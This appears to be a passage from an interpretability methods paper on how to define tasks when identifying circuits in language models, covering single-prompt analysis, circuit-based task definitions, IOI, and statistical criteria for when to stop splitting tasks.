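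Analyzing a single prompt requires no assumption about which prompts belong together, and it suits a researcher who wants to explain one particular answer. Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2-2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that an MLP block writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. However, a circuit for one prompt gives no basis for predicting how the model will handle another, and a flexible search can more easily find a solution that works by accident when it has only one prompt to fit.

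Wu and colleagues propose a fourth unit, which defines a task as all the prompts that engage the same circuit. Rai and colleagues similarly argue that the model's own computation should set the boundaries of a circuit, because combining several mechanisms in one circuit makes it hard to work out what the shared components do. Defining a task this way also helps anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing a circuit, because it identifies the prompts on which the edit should work. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how far to trust such an edit.

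It is hard to decide what counts as "the same circuit". Chen and colleagues found many circuits with little overlap for the same IOI prompts, so we can't require identical edges. Checking whether circuits work on each other's prompts, to within the noise, is more workable, but it does not always divide prompts into groups. Circuits for neighbouring positions in a list can work on each other's prompts while those for the first and last positions do not, in which case any boundary between positions would be arbitrary. A model can also use several mechanisms on one prompt, as in entity binding, so that prompt would belong to more than one group.

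Researchers should use the task as people define it to decide which answers are correct and which contrasts the test must include. To decide how far a claim about a circuit extends, they should test whether the circuit transfers to other prompts. They could then report that a circuit performs IOI on one set of wordings but not on another, without redefining IOI to fit the circuit.

### When to stop splitting

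A further split is worth making if the current circuit fails on an identifiable group of new prompts, or if swapping circuits between two candidate groups reduces performance in both directions by more than swapping circuits between repeated searches of one group does. Low overlap between the circuits is not enough on its own.

Splitting should stop if the circuits work on each other's prompts and every part that is large enough to measure passes. It should also stop before the parts lose the contrast that defines the task. A researcher might still study parts without that contrast to find shortcuts, but a circuit that works on one of them does not show that a component is unnecessary for the task.

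The number of comparisons also limits how finely a task can be split. Fifteen wordings in two name orders make 30 parts and 30 × 29 = 870 directed transfers. At a 5% error rate, about 44 of these would fail by chance even if the model handled every prompt alike. Smaller parts also have noisier scores. If a new split produces differences no larger than those between random groups of the same size, the available prompts don't justify it, although a larger sample might.
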